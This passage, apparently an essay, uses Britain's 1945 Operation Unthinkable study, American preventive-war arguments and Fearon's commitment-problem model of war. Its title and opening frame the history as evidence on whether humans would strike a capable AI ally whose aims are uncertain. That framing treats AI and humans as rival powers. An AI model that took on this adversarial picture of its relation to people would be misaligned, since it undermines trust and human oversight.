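# Proposals to attack the Soviet Union at the end of the Second World War, and whether a human faction would strike a powerful AI ally

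## The wartime alliance and the logic of preventive war

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies from 1941 to 1945. Two weeks after the German surrender, British military planners submitted a study of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Over the next five years, some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to, at first before it could build atomic bombs and later before it could stockpile them. The British and American governments both rejected the idea. A human group may one day face a similar choice after beating its rivals with the help of an AI ally, a capable AI system whose aims the group cannot be sure of. The years from 1945 to 1950 offer some evidence on whether people in such a position attack while they still can.

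### The alliance and the quarrel over Poland

Britain went to war in September 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland. The Soviet Union was then Germany's partner, and it took eastern Poland under a pact of August 1939. It became Britain's ally only in June 1941, when Germany invaded it. The United States joined them that December, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war.

When Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met at Yalta in Crimea from 4 to 11 February 1945, the Soviet army held most of Poland. A communist-led Polish government, formed in Lublin and by then based in Warsaw, ran the country under Soviet protection, while a rival government was in exile in London. The three leaders' declaration on liberated Europe, printed in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference* (1945), promised interim governments "broadly representative of all democratic elements"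 and early free elections. For Poland, they agreed to reorganise the existing government to include other democratic leaders and then hold a free vote.

The Polish clause could be read in two ways. The Americans and the British took it to mean a new government in which the Warsaw group would be one of several groups. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told his British counterpart Anthony Eden that the text referred to reorganising the Warsaw government and did not mention the London one, according to a record the U.S. State Department has published.

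The dispute reached the White House on 23 April, eleven days after Roosevelt died and Harry Truman became president. *Memorandum by Mr. Charles E. Bohlen, Assistant to the Secretary of State* (Bohlen, 1945) records what Truman's advisers said when he asked each for his view. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, spoke first and said that the Soviet government had kept its word on the big military matters and had often done better than it promised. He wanted to know what it was after in the border countries before anyone forced the issue. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, thought that if the Russians were going to be rigid, a showdown now was better than one later. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said he had left Yalta expecting no free government in Poland. General Marshall, the army chief, hoped for Soviet help against Japan and said the Russians could delay it "until we had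 done all the dirty work". General Deane, head of the American military mission in Moscow, believed they would join the war against Japan anyway.

Nobody at the meeting proposed war, and Truman said he did not intend to deliver an ultimatum. Bohlen's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945) records Truman telling Molotov later that day that American friendship depended on both sides keeping their agreements and could not be "a one way street". Molotov replied that his government stood by Yalta, that others abandoning the decisions could not put it in breach, and that Poland was a neighbour in which it had a very great interest.

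The quarrel ended in a partial settlement. Truman sent Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's old confidant, to Moscow, where he opened talks with Stalin on 26 May. *Memorandum by the Assistant to the Secretary of State (Bohlen)* (Bohlen, 1945) lists Poland and the Far East among the subjects. By July a few Poles from outside the Warsaw group had joined the government, and Britain and the United States had recognised it and withdrawn recognition from the London exiles. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement on the Polish Question*, a text prepared at Potsdam, the three powers took note of these changes "with pleasure". The new government promised free elections, but according to Milestone Documents' *Yalta Conference Joint Statement*, that promise was not fulfilled until 1989.

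### Where the armies stood in May 1945

Soviet troops held Berlin, Vienna, Budapest and Warsaw. American troops stood on the Elbe, well inside the part of Germany the Allies had assigned to Soviet occupation. In *Prime Minister Churchill to President Truman*, Churchill urged that the western armies hold the positions they had reached, from Yugoslavia and Austria up to Lübeck on the Baltic, until the three Allied leaders could meet.

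Churchill feared what would happen once the Western armies went home. In *Churchill post Yalta*, a telegram to Truman dated 12 May, Churchill (1945) wrote that half the American air force in Europe had begun to move to the Pacific, the Canadians would certainly leave, and British forces would shrink too. He warned that in a year or two the West might have a handful of divisions on the continent, mostly French, against two or three hundred Soviet ones. He expected that everything east of a line from Lübeck through Trieste to Corfu would soon be in Soviet hands, and that the Russians would be able to advance to the North Sea and the Atlantic if they chose.

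The military balance already favored the Soviet Union. The planners who studied an attack that month, under the name Operation Unthinkable, put Soviet superiority in Central Europe at about three to one, according to The National Archives' *Operation Unthinkable* (1945). The United States was also still preparing to invade the Japanese home islands and had not yet tested an atomic bomb. Stalin had promised at Yalta to attack Japan within two or three months of Germany's defeat.

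Churchill concluded from this that the three leaders should meet soon. He thought a settlement with Russia "before our strength has gone" mattered far more than any other issue. He saw that his side was losing bargaining power, and he wanted to use what remained in negotiations.

### May 1945 to September 1950

According to its catalogue entry at The National Archives, the British file on Unthinkable, *Contingency planning against possible Russian aggression*, contains papers from 22 May to 11 July 1945, followed by papers on joint planning with the Americans from August 1946. Americans argued about striking first mostly in the years after that. Their argument centred on the US atomic monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949.

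| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect |
| 22 May 1945 | Britain's Joint Planning Staff reports on Operation Unthinkable |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 17 July to 2 August 1945 | The three leaders meet at Potsdam |
| 6 to 9 August 1945 | American atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki; the Soviet Union enters the war against Japan |
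| 2 September 1945 | Japan signs its surrender |
| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy; the Soviet Union objects to the terms |
| March 1947 | Truman asks Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey, an early step in containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion without attacking the Soviet Union |
| June 1948 to May 1949 | Soviet forces blockade West Berlin |
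| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea |
| 25 August 1950 | Francis Matthews, the American navy secretary, speaks publicly in favour of starting a war to compel peace |
| 1 September 1950 | Truman rejects preventive war in a broadcast |

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, distinguishes pre-emptive attacks from preventive wars by what the attacker fears. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the opponent is about to strike. It starts a preventive war because it expects the opponent to be stronger later, although no attack is imminent. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

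A pre-emptive attack makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon pictures two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to. Fearon (1995) gives the exact condition in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. No peace can hold without an outside enforcer if a side's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (as shares of what they are fighting over). Fearon doubts that this extreme case often occurs. He argues that even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the value of striking first, they did not reason in this way.

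A preventive war requires only a power shift, which is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. It does not require an advantage in surprise. The proposals of 1945 to 1950 were preventive in this sense, whatever they were called. In his telegram, Churchill predicted that the Western armies would shrink while the Soviet army stayed in place. He did not claim that a Soviet attack was coming.

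### The commitment problem

Fearon argues that a state's decline does not by itself explain why it would fight early. War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing the stakes roughly in proportion to their chances. A rising state has good reason to offer such a deal, since it does not want a war while it is still weak. An explanation of preventive war therefore has to show why the declining state would turn the offer down.

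Fearon's answer is the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Even if the promise is sincere, once the balance of power has shifted that side can demand more, the other side will have to give way, and no court can hold the stronger side to the old terms. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism is at work in pre-emptive attack.

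In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. His example is again 1914. Austria-Hungary had reason to fear Russia's growing army even if it never invaded, because Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. A Russian promise to hold back would have been pointless because it was plainly unenforceable. The promise of Polish elections had the same problem. It was easy to make in July 1945, but by the time the elections were due, the western armies that might have enforced it had gone home.

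A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods, today and tomorrow, with a prize worth 1 in each, and one war settles both. The declining side wins with probability p1 if it fights today and p2 if it waits until tomorrow. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by c, and it values both periods equally.

If it fights today, it has a chance p1 of winning two prizes and pays c, so war is worth 2 × p1 − c. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for today is the whole prize, worth 1, which the rising side hands over to avoid a war. Tomorrow the rising side is strong and will concede only the minimum that prevents a war then, which is what the declining side could get by fighting at that point: p2 − c. The most that peace can offer is therefore 1 + p2 − c, and the declining side strikes if

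2 × p1 − c > 1 + p2 − c.

If p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.3 and c = 0.1, war is worth 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the declining side, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. Even if the rising side gives up everything it has today, peace is worth less than war, so the declining side strikes.

With p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.3 and c = 0.4, war today is worth 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the declining side and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, so a bargain exists. (The formula slightly understates the value of peace. War tomorrow would be worth −0.1 to the declining side, so it would rather give up tomorrow's prize without a fight, and the true maximum is 1.) If the rising side concedes, say, 0.7 of today's prize and keeps all of tomorrow's, both sides do better than they would by fighting.

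The bargain fails when the fall in the declining side's chances of winning, p1 − p2, is larger than 1 − p1, its chance of losing a war today. A drop of 0.3 is enough for a side that would win nine times in ten today, but not for one that would win six times in ten. The cost of war appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, at least while p2 is no smaller than c, so a high cost does not explain the peace in the second case. Even with c = 0.1, war in that case is worth 0.9 and peace up to 1.2, and the bargain survives. A power shift therefore leads to an attack only if the declining side is fairly sure of winning now and the rising side can neither bind itself nor make large enough concessions in advance.

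The last condition depends heavily on how long the future is. In the two-period version today's prize is half of everything at stake, which makes an advance payment generous. Fearon's own model has no last period, and each side multiplies the value of every further period by a factor δ, a little below 1. If P1 and P2 are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and C is the declining side's cost of war, the declining side attacks when

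δ × P2 − P1 > C × (1 − δ)².

With the values from the peaceful second case (P1 = 0.5, P2 = 0.7, C = 0.4 and δ = 0.9), the left side of this formula is 0.13 and the right side is 0.004, so the declining side attacks. The power shift is the same as before, but one period's concession is now small compared with the losses from the long stretch of weaker bargaining that follows. Baliga and Sjöström prove a more general result: if both sides are patient enough, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace through a foreseeable power shift, however they negotiate. The two-period model therefore offers little reassurance, because the peace in its second case depends on the assumption that the rising side can provide a large part of the total compensation immediately.

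A rising state may be able to avoid attack without having to be trusted. Fearon points out that it can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength for this purpose, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. For the Soviet Union after 1945, the nearest equivalent would have been to forgo atomic weapons under inspections that the Americans considered reliable.

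### What the model leaves out

The largest omission in Fearon's argument is doubt about the rival's aims. He assumes that each side understands the other's motives perfectly, to show that war can come about even then. In April 1945, Truman's advisers disagreed about Soviet motives. Forrestal saw a drive to dominate neighbouring countries, while Stimson thought the Russians were perhaps being more realistic about Soviet security than the Americans were.

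Such doubt can change the answer. Suppose, in the first case above, that the declining side thinks its partner might want nothing that the declining side values, and so might leave it the whole prize both today and tomorrow. Peace with such a partner would be worth 2, compared with 1.2 for peace with a partner that presses its advantage and 1.7 for war. The declining side should then hold off if it thinks the chance that its partner is harmless is above 62.5 per cent. Doubt can also strengthen the case for war, if the partner might do something worse tomorrow than drive a hard bargain.

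The model also treats each state as one person with one set of interests and reliable figures for p1 and p2. Real governments have voters, tired soldiers and divided cabinets, and they guess at their chances. In the model, war ends the contest for good, whereas a beaten country may rebuild. The model leaves out moral objections to starting a war, unless they are counted as part of c. It has only two players, so an attack cannot damage the declining side's relations with anyone else. In May 1945, when some wanted to confront the Soviet Union, Marshall still hoped for its help against Japan.

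## Britain's 1945 plan to attack the Soviet Union

### Churchill's case

At the end of April 1945 Churchill sent Stalin a long telegram about Poland, and Stalin's reply convinced him that letters would get them no further. On 4 May he told Eden, who was in San Francisco with the British delegation, what he wanted instead (*Telegram from the Prime Minister W. Churchill to the Foreign Secretary*, Churchill, 1945).

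Churchill's immediate worry was that the American troops on the Elbe would withdraw, as agreed, to their own occupation zone. He wrote that this would move Russian power forward 120 miles on a front of 300 or 400 miles. The real Russian frontier would then run from the North Cape in Norway to the Isonzo river in north-eastern Italy, with Berlin, Vienna, Budapest, Belgrade, Bucharest and Sofia behind it and Poland deep inside Russian-held territory. He expected Moscow to run these countries through the police, though not necessarily to impose its economic system on all of them.

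Churchill thought the West had two main things to bargain with. Its armies could stay where they were until the Russians satisfied it about Poland, how long Soviet troops would stay in Germany, and conditions in the Balkans. It could also offer Stalin something he wanted, easier passage for Soviet ships out of the Black Sea and the Baltic. Churchill thought both would lose their value once the American armies weakened, and he saw very little prospect of preventing a third world war if those armies left with nothing settled. Two days later, in a telegram printed in the *Truman Papers* (Churchill, 1945), he told the president more mildly that once the victory celebrations were over, they should show the Soviets "how much we have to offer or withhold".

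Churchill was right about the American timetable. According to the editors' notes to his message, General Marshall told the British military representative in Washington on 16 May that the United States had 3.27 million men in Europe and would have 1.56 million there by December. But Churchill was guessing about the Soviet side, and on 12 May he offered Truman no evidence that Russia would keep its huge army in service.

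Churchill was still pressing the point at the end of May, when Truman sent Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, to see him. According to Davies's report, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, Churchill argued at length that an American withdrawal would risk disaster. He told Davies that the secret police who came with communism horrified him more than communism itself.

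A clash could also have started by accident. Jonathan Walker, who has written a book on the British plan, described two places where this was a danger in a talk published by The National Archives. Around Trieste, British troops and Yugoslav communist partisans were racing to occupy the same territory, and British planners feared that Stalin would back the Yugoslavs if shooting started. Farther north, British forces closed the road into Denmark about twelve hours before Soviet troops arrived, amid false reports that Soviet parachutists were landing in Copenhagen.

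None of these messages proposes an attack, but in the same weeks Churchill ordered his military chiefs to study what those armies could do if they fought. Field Marshal Sir Alan Brooke (later Lord Alanbrooke), the head of the British Army, described the order about ten years afterwards in notes quoted in *Churchill's "Unthinkable" War* (Lewis, 1998), a letter to the *Daily Telegraph*. Brooke recalled that Churchill was anxious at seeing "that Russian bear sprawled over Europe" and wanted the chiefs to examine whether they could drive Soviet forces back to Russia before the British and the Americans demobilised. The study therefore responded to the same shift in power as the telegrams.

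### What the planners had to assume

Three officers of the Joint Planning Staff, Grantham, Thompson and Dawson, did the work. They dated their report 22 May and began it by listing what their instructions told them to take for granted. In the transcript published by The National Archives the assumptions are these:

- Public opinion in the British Empire and the United States fully supports the war, so the troops' morale stays high.
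- The Polish armed forces give full help, and the Allies can use German manpower and what is left of German industry.
- The other Western countries lend bases and facilities but add no troops to the count.
- Russia allies itself with Japan.
- Hostilities open on 1 July 1945.
- The armies go on sending men home and to the Pacific until 1 July, and then stop.

The assumption about Japan made the attackers' position worse, and the one about troop movements left them with a smaller army on the first day than they had in May. The assumption about public opinion did the most to make the plan look possible, and it was the least believable. British and American newspapers had spent years praising the Red Army. Britain also had a general election on 5 July, which would have been the fifth day of a war against an ally. Walker doubts that the troops would have kept their morale if their officers had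 told them to start again a couple of weeks after they reached their goal.

Using German troops would have been almost as awkward. According to the historian Giles Milton's *Operation Unthinkable*, General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military adviser, thought such a policy "absolutely impossible for the leaders of democratic countries even to contemplate". German help would also have come late. The planners hoped for ten German divisions, but Walker's written account explains that the Allies would have had to re-equip them first, and that they could not have been ready by 1 July. In a passage of the same account, reprinted by the American magazine The National Interest, he says they would have arrived in the autumn. Milton says the plan included rearming the SS, but Walker, who has worked through the plan in more detail, says it did not.

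The list mentions the Americans only as a public that supports the war, yet the whole operation depended on their army. Walker says the British planners expected the United States would have to take part but did not consult it at this stage. Because of what they called the special need for secrecy, they did not consult the ordinary staffs of their own service ministries either.

### Total war or a quick success

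The planners wrote that the political object was to "impose upon Russia the will of the United States and British Empire", though this might mean no more than "a square deal for Poland". The rest of the report depends on their next point, that even a limited aim could lead to total war, in which each side fights until the other can no longer resist. A quick defeat might persuade the Russians to give way, at least for a time, but they could instead choose total war and were in a position to wage it.

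The planners therefore worked through two hypotheses. The first was that only victory in a total war would be enough. The second was that the politicians had judged a quick success to be enough and that nobody needed to worry about what happened afterwards.

The planners saw two military ways to win a total war. The Allies could occupy so much of Russia that it lost the means to fight, or they could destroy its armies in the field. A revolution in the Soviet Union would have been a third way to win, but the planners said they were not competent to judge its chances.

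The Germans had reached the outskirts of Moscow, the Volga and the Caucasus, but the Soviet Union had gone on fighting by moving its factories, developing new resources and using supplies from its allies. The planners could see practically no limit to how far the Allies would have to advance. The Western powers would hardly have kept supplying an enemy, however, and Walker notes that the Soviet air force imported half its high-grade aviation fuel and depended on the West for aluminium. This favoured the attack, though the loss of supplies would have mattered more in a long war than in a short one.

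Destroying the Soviet armies looked no easier, given their three-to-one advantage in Central Europe. The planners judged Allied organisation better, Allied equipment slightly better and Allied morale higher, and they thought only about a third of the Soviet divisions were of a high standard. But the Soviet commanders were competent, and their army had beaten the Germans. To defeat it decisively, the Allies would have needed to deploy a large share of America's resources in Europe and rearm both the Germans and the Western European armies. The planners called this "a very long term project". They would not predict who would win, and were certain only that an Allied victory would take a very long time.

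The remaining option was a quick success, and the planners listed its risks before describing an attack. If the politicians had misjudged Stalin and he refused the terms, Britain and America might be committed to a total war after all. The fighting would spread beyond one region, so they had to expect a worldwide struggle from the start. Even if everything went to plan, the result would not last, because Soviet military power would be unbroken and Russia could restart the war whenever it chose.

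Together, these warnings undermine almost all of the second hypothesis. If the Allies had won their battle in Poland and Stalin had fought on, they would have been in the long war they hoped to avoid. If he had signed an agreement, he would have kept his army, and only a large Allied force nearby could have held him to it. Churchill wanted to act because those forces were about to go home, and a quick victory would have given their soldiers no reason to stay. A year or two later, the West would have been in the position he feared, facing an enemy that now had a grievance. A limited war would have had the same commitment problem as the peace it was meant to replace. Judging by his later notes in Lewis's letter, Brooke saw the difficulty. The best he could hope for was to push the Russians back to about where the Germans had got to. He asked "And then what?" and whether the Allies were to stay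 mobilised indefinitely to hold them there.

### The attack and the odds

After giving these warnings, the planners worked out an attack as instructed. The official maps have never been found, and Walker thinks that they were destroyed or that the government still holds them. He has drawn his own from the movements the planners describe.

In his reconstruction, the Allies would have advanced into Poland in two thrusts. The northern thrust ran from Stettin towards Bydgoszcz, then curved up to the Baltic coast, with a further assault on Gdańsk. The southern one ran through Cottbus and Poznań to Wrocław. If both succeeded and the Soviet armour lost the battle between them, the Allies would have stopped on a line from Gdańsk to Wrocław and waited for Stalin to return to negotiations. The southern flank was the weak point, because Czechoslovakia was full of Soviet troops who could strike north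 and cut off the advance.

Milton puts the decisive battle near Schneidemühl, now Piła in north-western Poland, after the Allies had driven the Red Army back to the Oder and Neisse rivers. He expects more than 8,000 tanks would have taken part, compared with 6,000 at Kursk in 1943. Thompson, the army member of the team, wrote of "staking everything upon one great battle" against very heavy odds. Surprise would have been the attackers' only real advantage. The German divisions due in the autumn would have arrived too late for the opening battle. If the Allies had not won before winter, they would have been in a total war.

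According to Walker, the planners expected the Red Army to hit back elsewhere by entering Norway and going as far south as Trondheim, invading Greece and Turkey, and seizing the oil of Iraq and Iran. They also expected Stalin to order communists in the French, Italian and Dutch resistance movements to sabotage the Allied rear, which was already crowded with refugees.

Writers on Unthinkable quote several ratios for the balance of forces. The ratios are all based on the planners' estimates, but they measure different things.

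| What the figure compares | Western Allies | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces in Central Europe, as the main report puts it | not given | not given | about 3 to 1 for the Soviet side |
| Infantry divisions on 1 July | 80 | 228 | 2.85 to 1 for the Soviet side |
| Armoured divisions on 1 July | 23 | 36 | 1.6 to 1 for the Soviet side |
| Infantry and armour together | 103 | 264 | 2.6 to 1 for the Soviet side |
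| Divisions that could fight in the planned offensive | 47 | 170 | 3.6 to 1 for the Soviet side |
| Tactical aircraft | 6,048 | 11,802 | 1.95 to 1 for the Soviet side |
| Strategic bombers | 2,750 | 960 | 2.9 to 1 for the Allies |

The often-quoted Soviet advantage of 2.5 to 1 compares all divisions in Europe and the Middle East, and adding up the infantry and armour gives nearly the same ratio. The advantage was greater in Central Europe, where the Soviet Union had concentrated its army. It was greatest in the offensive itself, where 47 Allied divisions would have faced 170 Soviet ones, because fewer than half of the Allied divisions could take part. Walker breaks this down into four to one in infantry and two to one in armour. The ratio for the offensive was the one relevant to the plan, although any of these ratios would have discouraged an attacker.

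The Allies had a clear advantage only in heavy bombers, and it would have been hard to use. The bombers would at first have had to fly from England, and moving their bases into Germany would have taken months. Once within range, they would have had fewer big industrial centres to attack than in Germany. Walker thinks their best targets would have been troop concentrations, railways, river crossings and the long Soviet supply lines.

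The planners had good reason to expect a hard fight on the ground too. The Red Army had about seven million men, six million of them in the west. Many were exhausted, and Stalin's purges had removed many able officers. But the army's equipment had improved during the war, and it had captured huge numbers of German anti-tank weapons.

### The Chiefs of Staff reject the attack

Brooke read the report on 24 May and wrote in his diary that the idea was "fantastic" and the chance of success "quite impossible". He added that Russia was all-powerful in Europe from then on. On 31 May he wrote that the chiefs had met that morning and were more convinced than ever that the idea was "unthinkable". Lewis quotes both entries, which matter because Brooke wrote them at the time and had no reason to soften them for Churchill.

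The Chiefs of Staff sent Churchill their verdict on 8 June (9 June in some accounts). Brooke wrote on their behalf, in the text Milton quotes, that once fighting began it would be "beyond our power to win a quick but limited success" and Britain would be committed to a long war against heavy odds. Those odds would become "fanciful" if the Americans grew tired of the war and turned to the Pacific. Milton also presents Brooke's phrase about the chance of success as part of the chiefs' conclusion, but it comes from his diary entry of two weeks earlier.

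In June 1945 the chiefs of staff thought Britain had a poor chance of winning, even assuming help from an ally that nobody had asked. The West was not strong enough to attack then, although Churchill was probably right that it would be weaker in Europe a year later.

Churchill did not argue. On 10 June he instead asked the planners how Britain could defend itself if war with Russia came in the near future, and he kept the same code name for the new study. History Learning Site reports that he first described an attack on the Red Army as "a highly improbable event" and then changed the words to "purely hypothetical contingency". If he made the change in his instruction of 10 June, he was more likely describing war with Russia in general, since by then he was asking about defence. The wording does not fit the idea that he had badly wanted to attack and been overruled.

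Milton quotes Churchill's warning to Eden about a third world war as evidence that Churchill regretted the chiefs' decision. But Churchill sent the warning on 4 May, before the planners had written anything and five weeks before the chiefs replied, so it cannot show what he thought of their answer. It does show why he asked for the study.

### Washington and the withdrawal

History Learning Site also says that Truman made clear to Churchill that America wanted no part in Unthinkable. This is hard to reconcile with Walker's claim that the British had not consulted the Americans. Milton says that nobody recorded whether they did. Truman certainly turned down Churchill's other proposal, to hold the line on the Elbe and use it to bargain.

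The exchange appears in the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*, which gives dates and summaries for the American documents on the Potsdam conference. On 9 May Truman agreed that the three leaders should meet, but he preferred that the request come from Stalin. On 14 May, replying to Churchill's telegram about the shrinking armies, he said that nobody could guess what Soviet policy would be, and that he wanted reports from the embassies in Moscow before fixing a time or place.

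On 28 May Truman suggested to Stalin, through Hopkins, that they meet around 15 July. Churchill asked for mid-June or, failing that, one of the first three days of July. On 4 June he told Truman again that he wanted an earlier date and that the American withdrawal worried him. Truman answered the next day that he could not come before the 15th, and Churchill gave in.

Truman also wanted to get to know Stalin before the two of them met with Churchill, and Davies carried that message to London. Churchill took it badly, and said in a telegram of 31 May, printed in the *Leahy Papers* (Churchill, 1945), that he would not attend a meeting that merely continued one between Truman and Stalin. He wanted the three to meet "simultaneously and on equal terms". On 7 June Truman agreed that all three should be at the first meeting.

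On 14 June Truman told Stalin he was confident that continued Soviet-American cooperation would keep the peace. On 18 June he told Stalin that American commanders had orders to begin moving into the agreed zones on 1 July, the day the planners had assumed war with the Soviet Union would start. The Western armies were to begin pulling back that day, and by the time the conference opened they had left the ground Churchill wanted to bargain with. The United States also still had a war to finish in the Pacific, and on 18 June Truman and his advisers went over the details of the campaign against Japan.

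### The defensive study of July 1945

The planners finished their second report on 11 July. According to Walker, they assumed that the Red Army had overrun Western Europe and reached the North Sea and the Atlantic, but did not discuss how or how fast it had done so. They considered four ways in which it might then attack Britain.

The Soviet Union could try to cut Britain's sea routes, but the planners judged that its submarines and aircraft were far less capable than Germany's had been and would need some years to catch up. It could try to invade, but it had little experience of landing from the sea and almost no merchant fleet to supply an army ashore, so the planners thought that an invasion was also years away. A conventional air attack was a more serious danger, because the Soviet air force was very large and the flight from France was short. The RAF could expect to inflict heavy losses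 but still might not win.

The planners worried most about rockets and pilotless aircraft, both of which Germany had used to bombard London. They expected the Russians to soon begin mass-producing these weapons and to fire far more of them than the Germans had, and they saw no effective way to reduce the attack. Walker thinks the planners expected this too soon. The Soviets had captured plans of the German V-2 rocket and were about to take over the factory at Nordhausen, but they had no complete rockets and too few German scientists.

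The planners considered holding footholds across the Channel, such as Brittany, Cherbourg, Denmark or the western Netherlands, to keep the launching sites out of range. They rejected the idea because protecting London would have required a continuous front well inside France and the Low Countries. A foothold would also have shown the enemy exactly where any return to the continent would begin. Denmark had too few usable harbours, and the other footholds would have had room for little more air power than their garrisons needed.

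The planners proposed to defend Britain with forces based in Britain itself. About twenty British and American divisions would hold the south of the country, most of them in the south-east. The planners wanted 230 fighter squadrons, 100 tactical bomber squadrons and 200 heavy bomber squadrons in support, and to find these they would have kept RAF squadrons back from the Far East. So even the defence of the British Isles relied on American help, which the planners never needed to request because nothing came of the study.

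Churchill was on holiday in south-western France when the chiefs received the report. Walker says he had decided not to look at any papers, and that he flew straight from Bordeaux to Berlin on 15 July for the Potsdam conference. The Americans tested the first atomic bomb the next day, and Truman told Churchill about it on 18 July. Brooke found him delighted and "completely carried away", certain that the Allies no longer needed the Russians against Japan and now had something to "redress the balance with the Russians". For the first time since May, Churchill believed the balance was shifting in his favour, and in later years he talked of an atomic ultimatum. He had little time to act on this belief in 1945, because the election of 5 July put him out of office before the end of the month.

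### Two common errors about the plan

Churchill ordered a study of an attack but did not approve one, though popular accounts of Unthinkable often say he did. His Chiefs of Staff clearly advised against it, and he moved on to another subject. The planners had written an appreciation, a paper on whether something can be done, and no army received orders from it. An attack would have required the agreement of both the British cabinet and the United States.

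Churchill took at least one practical step beyond planning. On 14 May, eight days before the planners reported, Field Marshal Montgomery flew to London to see him. To Montgomery's surprise, Churchill ordered him not to destroy captured German weapons, in case the Allies needed them against the Soviet Union. The order shows that Churchill was keeping that possibility open. Walker also notes that Britain released only about three thousand servicemen a day in May and June, and suspects that someone at the top was slowing the releases. This is weaker evidence, because Britain was still at war with Japan and needed men there. Churchill might have pressed for the attack if the chiefs had told him it could work, but nobody can know.

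The chiefs rejected the attack because of the size of the Red Army and their doubts about American staying power. The other error is to say that they feared a Soviet atomic reply. When they gave their verdict on 8 June, no country had an atomic bomb. The first American test was more than five weeks away, and the first Soviet test more than four years away. Gateway to Russia's *How the West planned to crush the USSR immediately after WWII* quotes a passage from Churchill's memoirs in which he wrote that the atomic bomb was "still unborn" in this period. The nearest thing to an atomic threat in the British papers is the fear of rockets in the July study, a month after the chiefs had rejected the attack.

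The planners had instructions to assume that Japan would side with the Soviet Union. Some retellings also get this wrong. History Hit, for example, lists Japanese forces among those who would have supported the British and the Americans.

### Secrecy, the leak and the release of the file

Walker says that only Churchill, the three Chiefs of Staff and the immediate planning team knew of the plan. The Poles did not know about it, although they had the most to gain and the planners were counting on all of the roughly 250,000 men they had under arms in the West.

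Several writers nevertheless believe that Moscow found out. They usually name Guy Burgess, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, as the source. Andrew Lownie's 2016 biography of Burgess supports this. Some add that Marshal Zhukov then put his troops in Poland on alert. But according to History Hit, it is unknown whether Stalin ever heard of the plan.

A leak is quite plausible. Soviet agents in Whitehall had already told Moscow about British and American work on the atomic bomb, and a plan to attack the Soviet Union would have interested them at least as much. But very few people knew of the plan, and the planners had not told even the service ministries.

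If Zhukov ordered an alert, it does not settle the question, because he had other reasons for concern. The British had disarmed about 700,000 German soldiers but were keeping them organised in their old units, and were guarding large compounds of German guns and aircraft. A Soviet officer in Germany could have become suspicious of British intentions from this without any spy.

Stalin's dealings with the Americans also reveal little about whether he knew of the plan. On 30 May he accepted the date for Potsdam, and on 6 June, according to the Office of the Historian, he confirmed to Hopkins that he would keep his promise about the war in the Far East. He might have behaved differently if he had believed that his allies were about to attack him. But a well-informed spy could also have told him that the British chiefs thought the plan hopeless. Settling the matter would take a Soviet document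 that describes the plan. The available evidence makes a leak likely, but no one has shown that it changed anything Stalin did.

The British public did not learn of the plan for more than fifty years. According to Walker, the government opened most of the Joint Planning Staff's papers in 1972 but held some back. Researchers who had heard rumours of an "unthinkable" plan noticed the gaps and asked the Cabinet Office, which told them no such plan existed. The file appeared in the Public Record Office in 1998, in a grey folder marked "Russia: Threat to Western Civilisation". Walker assumes that officials no longer worried about offending Moscow once the Cold War was over. The *Daily Telegraph* reported the find on 1 October, and Lewis's letter with Brooke's diary entries followed four days later.

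The folder's papers on later staff talks with the Americans run to February 1947, according to The National Archives. When the two countries' military chiefs met informally on 30 August 1946, they discussed how a war might start by accident around Trieste and where their armies should retreat if it did. General Eisenhower, by then the American army chief, preferred retreating to the Low Countries rather than Italy because they were closer to Britain. History Learning Site nevertheless describes the talks as senior Americans reviving Unthinkable, the 1945 plan to attack the Soviet Union.

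## The American case for striking, 1945 to 1950

In June 1945 the British chiefs rejected an attack on the Soviet Union because the Red Army was too large. By August the United States alone had the atomic bomb, which might make up for the Red Army's size. The bomb also gave Americans a new reason to attack. Churchill had worried about the Western armies going home, while the Americans who wanted to strike first worried that Soviet bombers would one day be able to drop atomic bombs on New York.

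### The argument at its strongest

The advocates began from the claim that nothing could stop an atomic attack once it was on its way. A board of scientists and officers gave one of the fullest statements of this claim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had appointed the board to assess Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947) reproduces most of the board's report. Its members thought that fighters, radar and anti-aircraft guns might help if a warning came in time, but that the United States was too big and had too many targets for these to keep it safe. They thought concealment or deep shelters could protect a small military plant but not a city. They knew of no specific defence against the bomb and did not expect anyone to invent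 one.

They also thought the bomb had made surprise far more valuable. An aggressor who struck without warning could gain enough in the first assault to defeat a country that started out much stronger. Having more bombs than the enemy therefore gave less protection than it seemed to. Just after Hiroshima, TIME magazine had similarly written that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000.

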